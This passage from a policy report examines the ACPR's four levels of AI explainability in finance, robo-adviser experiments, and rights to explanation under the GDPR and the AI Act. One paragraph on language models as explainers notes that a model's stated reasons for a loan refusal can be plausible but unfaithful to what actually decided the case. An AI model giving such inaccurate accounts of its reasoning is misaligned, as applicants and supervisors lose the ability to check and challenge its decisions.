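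Respondents reported that cloud suppliers may change software or models often and without notice, which can make it impossible to rerun an old decision. Even a developer with full access may not get the same result twice. In the workshop on default risk, the consulting firm's first runs were not reproducible, and it had to fix this before anyone could replicate its model.

### Do explanations help customers?

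An explanation can be faithful to the model without helping the person who receives it. French law requires a seller who recommends a life-insurance contract to explain why it suits the client, and this explanation is close to level 2. The ACPR and Télécom Paris tested whether such explanations help, using a simplified robo-adviser called Robex. Users answered questions about their finances and goals, and Robex then recommended one of five fictional contracts with different degrees of risk.

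In *La motivation du conseil par les robo-advisors* (2023), the ACPR describes an experiment with 256 participants, most of them financial novices. Half received suitable advice, and half received advice that was too risky or too cautious for them. Within each half, one group saw a chart linking their characteristics to the recommended risk. A second could change some answers on the chart and watch the advice change. A third read the same information as a text-message conversation, and a fourth received no explanation. Each of the eight groups had 32 participants, according to the presentation *Quel degré de contrôle* (Bertrand, 2023). Participants then said whether the proposal suited them and answered questions about it, such as how risky it was on a scale from 1 to 5.

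*Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts* (Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell, 2023) reports that the explanations it tested did not significantly improve understanding, and did not help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. The conversational version increased trust, sometimes to the user's detriment. Participants with less education understood unsuitable proposals less well but were more inclined to accept them.

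With only 32 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The participants were also paid volunteers choosing among fictional contracts, and may have read less carefully than people investing their own savings. *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports a later trial with real clients, covering 4,645 life-insurance contracts at a leading French robo-adviser. Clients saw a chart of the factors behind their recommended risk profile for 2,291 of the contracts and no explanation for the other 2,354. The chart did not make clients more likely to accept the recommendation.

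This trial is a weaker test of level 2 than its size suggests. The chart showed what was typical of everyone with the same risk profile, not how the client's own answers had led to the recommendation. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of success, because a good explanation should lead some clients to reject unsuitable advice. Only the Robex experiment included advice that the researchers knew to be bad, and its explanations did not help people spot it. Firms therefore have little reason to assume that a level 2 explanation protects customers by itself. It may still protect them indirectly because, as Bertrand points out, written reasons leave a record that supervisors can check.

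### Language models as explainers

The ACPR's workshops did not study language models that write explanations. Financial institutions have since begun to experiment with them, according to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025). For example, a language model can turn SHAP values or rules into plain sentences for call-centre or compliance staff. Evite and colleagues warn that these sentences can be plausible without being faithful to the model being explained. This concern comes from earlier research, and they did not measure how often the problem occurs.

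In that use, a firm can at least compare the text with the numbers. If a language model wrote that high debt was the main reason for the invented refusal, the firm could spot the error from the Shapley values, because the missed payment contributed 17 points and high debt only 13. Checking is harder when the language model itself recommends the refusal and then explains why. Its explanation is also generated text and, as with TED, may repeat the reasons people usually give in such cases.

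Counterfactual tests still work here. A bank can delete a missed payment from a loan file and run the model again, several times if its answers vary. If the model still recommends refusal, the missed payment did not decide the case, even if the model's output gave it as the reason. SHAP is harder to apply, because a loan file may contain thousands of words whose meanings depend on one another. Replication requires the model's weights, which a bank does not have when it rents a closed model from a supplier.

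Explanations that are faithful to the model would still carry some risk. The conversational text in Robex contained the same information as the charts, but it still increased people's trust in bad advice.

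## How have other regulators and EU law dealt with the same problem?

No other regulator appears to have adopted the ACPR's four levels. Several share the underlying idea that an explanation should suit its recipient and the risk, but there is little sign that they took it from the ACPR. EU law now gives some customers a right to an explanation close to level 2.

### Who cites the ACPR, and for what

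The clearest citation of the ACPR's document is in the German central bank's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in the Financial Sector* (Deutsche Bundesbank, 2020), published five months later. One footnote lists the ACPR among several authorities that had already written on the subject. Another cites the document for the point that humans must remain responsible for decisions because nobody can hold an algorithm accountable. Neither footnote concerns the four levels of explanation.

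A French legal committee, the Haut Comité Juridique de la Place Financière de Paris, also cites the document in a June 2025 report requested by the ACPR and the French markets authority. The report lists it among earlier work by national and European bodies (Redon-Magloire, 2025, *Rapport du HCJP du 20 juin 2025*). This shows that French lawyers still knew of the document five years later, but not that they used the scale.

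Other texts resemble the ACPR's approach but do not appear to draw on it. An expert group convened by the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) wrote *Artificial Intelligence Governance Principles* (2021), which does not necessarily represent the authority's own position. For insurance pricing and underwriting, the group listed 17 kinds of information in a table, from whether the insurer uses AI to the code and training data, and sorted them by recipient: the consumer, the board, and the auditor or supervisor. This table is the closest equivalent to the ACPR's table of suggested levels, but the group credits a 2020 work by Van den Berg and Kuiper as its inspiration.

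*A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (Yeo, van der Heever and colleagues, 2023) ranks audiences by how much they need to know, with end-users at the bottom and regulators at the top. This ranking may draw on the same research, because the accompanying passage does not cite the ACPR and relies on a study of banks and supervisors, apparently by a team that included Van den Berg and Kuiper. In that study, supervisors considered every type of information relevant, while banks considered only some types relevant. Yeo and colleagues think this gap often delays the approval of new services. Their ranking covers the ACPR's first factor, the recipient, but leaves out the second, so a customer would get the same depth of explanation for a marketing offer as for a refused mortgage.

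Hammer (2024), in *Navigating the Neural Network*, proposes a taxonomy of explainability for financial regulators that groups AI applications by their potential impact and risks.

The most detailed recent treatment is *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), published by the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. It cites supervisors in the Netherlands, Switzerland, Singapore and elsewhere, but not the ACPR. Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), took part in a forum that discussed "levels of explainability". OSFI's *Why the biggest AI challenge may be explaining what it does* summarises the discussion without mentioning the ACPR, and warns readers not to treat the forum's views as OSFI guidance.

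| Source | What decides how much to explain | Link to the ACPR's document |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bundesbank, 2020 | The use and the stakeholder | Cites it, but not for the levels |
| EIOPA expert group, 2021 | The impact of the use and the recipient | Credits other researchers for its table |
| OSFI forum | What needs explaining, the recipient, how much is at stake, the model's complexity | None in the article |
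| Yeo and colleagues, 2023 | The recipient | Relies on another study |
| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, 2025 | How critical the use is and how complex the model is, with some tailoring to the audience | None |

### Complexity as a third factor

The Canadian forum and the Financial Stability Institute both add model complexity to the factors. Dupont and colleagues do not, and for a customer they seem to be right. A refused applicant needs the same reason whether the lender used a regression or a neural network. For a supervisor, complexity matters more because it makes errors harder to find. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call it somewhat ironic that existing rules on model risk, by taking complexity into account, make explainability most important for the models that lack it.

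The forum also uses "level" to describe the model, whereas the ACPR uses it to describe the explanation. In OSFI's account, a completely transparent model has a high level of explainability and an opaque one has a low level. But forum participants wanted firms to consider the necessary degree of explanation when they first select and design a model, much as Dupont and colleagues want the level to limit the choice of algorithm.

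### Whether other safeguards can replace an explanation

The other regulators differ most from the ACPR on what a firm should do when a model cannot be explained well enough. On the ACPR's scale, a firm that needs level 3 and cannot reach it has to choose another model. Deutsche Bundesbank considers a black box acceptable if the risks remain under control. In its view, banks may weigh a black box's benefits against those of a simpler model, and should compensate for the missing transparency with stricter controls.

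The insurance experts reached a similar position in 2021 and applied it to particular uses. They wanted a high degree of explainability for pricing, but accepted less for models that suggest which product to offer next, because the customer can decline. They also accepted less for models that flag possible fraud, because a person must investigate and the insurer must prove the fraud. But they warned that human review may not be enough if biased data lead the model to direct investigations at particular ethnic groups. They saw no practical alternative to black boxes for reading forms and photographs.

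Pérez-Cruz and colleagues go further and propose letting a bank use a complex model that fails the explainability standard if it performs unambiguously and significantly better than simpler ones and the shortfall in explainability is limited. In return, supervisors could require frequent stability tests, continuous monitoring of the outputs and automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme conditions. For models that calculate regulatory capital, they suggest allowing their use only for certain types of exposure or setting a stricter floor on the result. The ACPR's table puts the validation of solvency models at level 4 and doesn't provide for such an exchange.

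Such safeguards can protect the bank and its depositors from a bad model, but they do much less for applicants, who still do not know why they were refused and cannot easily challenge the decision. A waiver therefore makes more sense for explanations owed to supervisors than to customers.

A bank may have no means of explaining an outside supplier's model in depth, and national rules for such models differ. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that US guidance lets banks rely more on comparisons with benchmarks and on testing how outputs respond to changed inputs, and that Japan accepts validation based on the best available information. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates instead requires firms to treat a supplier's model as unfit for purpose if they do not fully understand it. That rule is closer to a level 4 requirement than anything the ACPR proposed for most uses, although level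 4 involves replicating a model, which is different from understanding it.

### Risk to the customer

The regulators also differ on whose risks they consider. Deutsche Bundesbank, as a prudential supervisor, treats ethical questions as outside its mandate unless they create risks for a bank. The ACPR also protects customers, but most of the risks in its table are risks to the firm.

EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) gives customers more weight. An insurer should first assess a system's impact, based on the sensitivity of the data, how many customers it affects and how vulnerable they are, how autonomously it acts, whether the insurance is compulsory or important for financial inclusion, and the effects on the insurer's own finances and legal obligations. The insurer should then adapt its explanations to how the system is used and who receives them. Supervisors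 and auditors should be able to obtain a "global and comprehensive explanation" of how the system functions. A customer who asks should be told, in plain language, how the system influenced a decision that materially affects them.

Under that test, a policyholder who receives a low compensation offer would have a good case for a level 2 explanation, rather than the level 1 that the ACPR suggested.

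EIOPA addressed the opinion to national insurance supervisors, including the ACPR, and will review their practices in August 2027, two years after publication. The opinion interprets existing insurance law and creates no new requirements. It does not cover systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk, such as those used to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

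### What a refused applicant can demand under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice set out what that information must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated the person's credit as too weak in an automated assessment.

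The Court held that the person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient. The Court added that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

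A level 1 explanation would probably fail this test, because the refused applicant in the invented example would know which data the lender used but not how that data led to the refusal. A good level 2 explanation would probably pass, since it gives the reason and the changes that would have secured the loan. The Court's suggestion is very close to a counterfactual explanation.

The requirement that lenders describe what they actually applied also limits which factors they can leave out of an explanation. Some teams in the ACPR's 2021 Tech Sprint thought customers should hear about factors they can change. According to Dupont, others objected that an applicant refused partly because of age should be told so, even though they can't change it. The judgment supports the second group, because an explanation that omits a decisive factor does not describe how the lender reached its decision.

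A deeper explanation is not necessarily better for the customer in law. A level 4 file full of code and parameters would fail the legal test because the customer could not understand it, which supports the ACPR's choice to start from the recipient. The file may still matter to a data protection authority or a court. A company that claims trade secrecy must give one of them the disputed information, and that body then decides how much the person may see. In France the authority would be the CNIL, whose needs Bertrand thought the ACPR had overlooked.

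The right is limited to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court extended this to an agency's credit score where the lender draws strongly on it. But if a loan officer genuinely weighs the model's output and makes the decision, the applicant may fall outside the rule. This could affect ordinary lending, since the banking group in the ACPR's credit workshop had planned for staff to confirm or override refusals.

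### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the AI Act narrows the gap. It applies when a firm bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a human makes the final choice. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

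The system's role, meaning what the model is for and where it enters the process, roughly corresponds to level 1. The main elements of the decision belong to level 2. For the invented refusal, the lender would have to say whether the loan officer relied on the 40% figure and that debt and the missed payment were decisive. Article 86 does not mention counterfactuals, and a court could accept a list of main reasons without them. Article 86 requires more than the GDPR on the human side of the decision and perhaps less on the model's logic.

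Within finance, the list covers only systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, apart from those used to detect financial fraud, and systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. None of the uses in the ACPR's table of suggested levels is on the list. The table omits credit, the use for which EU law now gives customers the strongest claim to an explanation.

### Which AI Act duties apply now

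Most of the AI Act's rules were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The first date applies to credit scoring and to life and health insurance, and the second to AI in regulated products such as machinery.

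| Duty | Recipient | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot | Customer | Applies |
| Tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them | Customer | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Supply instructions that allow users to interpret the system's output | The bank or insurer using the system | Postponed to December 2027 |
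| Keep technical documentation and logs | The firm and supervisors | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Explain an individual decision (Article 86) | Customer | Original date of August 2026, but practical effect uncertain |

The duty that already applies to chatbots does not reach even level 1, because customers learn that AI is present but not what it does.

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal delayed three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems but left the date of Article 86, which is outside that chapter, unchanged. However, Article 86 gives a right to an explanation only for high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in one of those three sections. A lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can invoke the right yet. An applicant could reply that the list of uses already identifies credit scoring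 clearly enough. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

### Does the ACPR still use the scale?

The last ACPR publication known to set out all four levels is Dupont's January 2022 report on the Tech Sprint. He again called the recipient one of the main factors in choosing a level, but he described the audiences differently, adding the staff who work with the system and the people who design it or check its compliance. He did not assign a numbered level to any audience. Beau did not use numbered levels when he set out the ACPR's approach to AI in 2025. The ACPR does not seem to have withdrawn the scale, but it has not made it a supervisory standard.

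According to the 2022 report, the ACPR's innovation team had begun to study how supervisors could audit AI systems, both on site and remotely, which Dupont called "a very nascent field of research". His main lesson from the Tech Sprint was that auditors need a range of methods and the freedom to change approach during an inspection, especially with black boxes. He also wanted any evaluation to include the people who work with the system.

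The AI Act makes the national authority that already supervises financial firms the default enforcer for high-risk systems those firms use in providing their services. In France, this points to the ACPR. The authority can obtain the documentation and the training and test data, but it can request the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. A level 4 review requires largely the same materials, but the ACPR's definition of level 4 starts with a line-by-line reading of the code, which the AI Act treats as a last resort.
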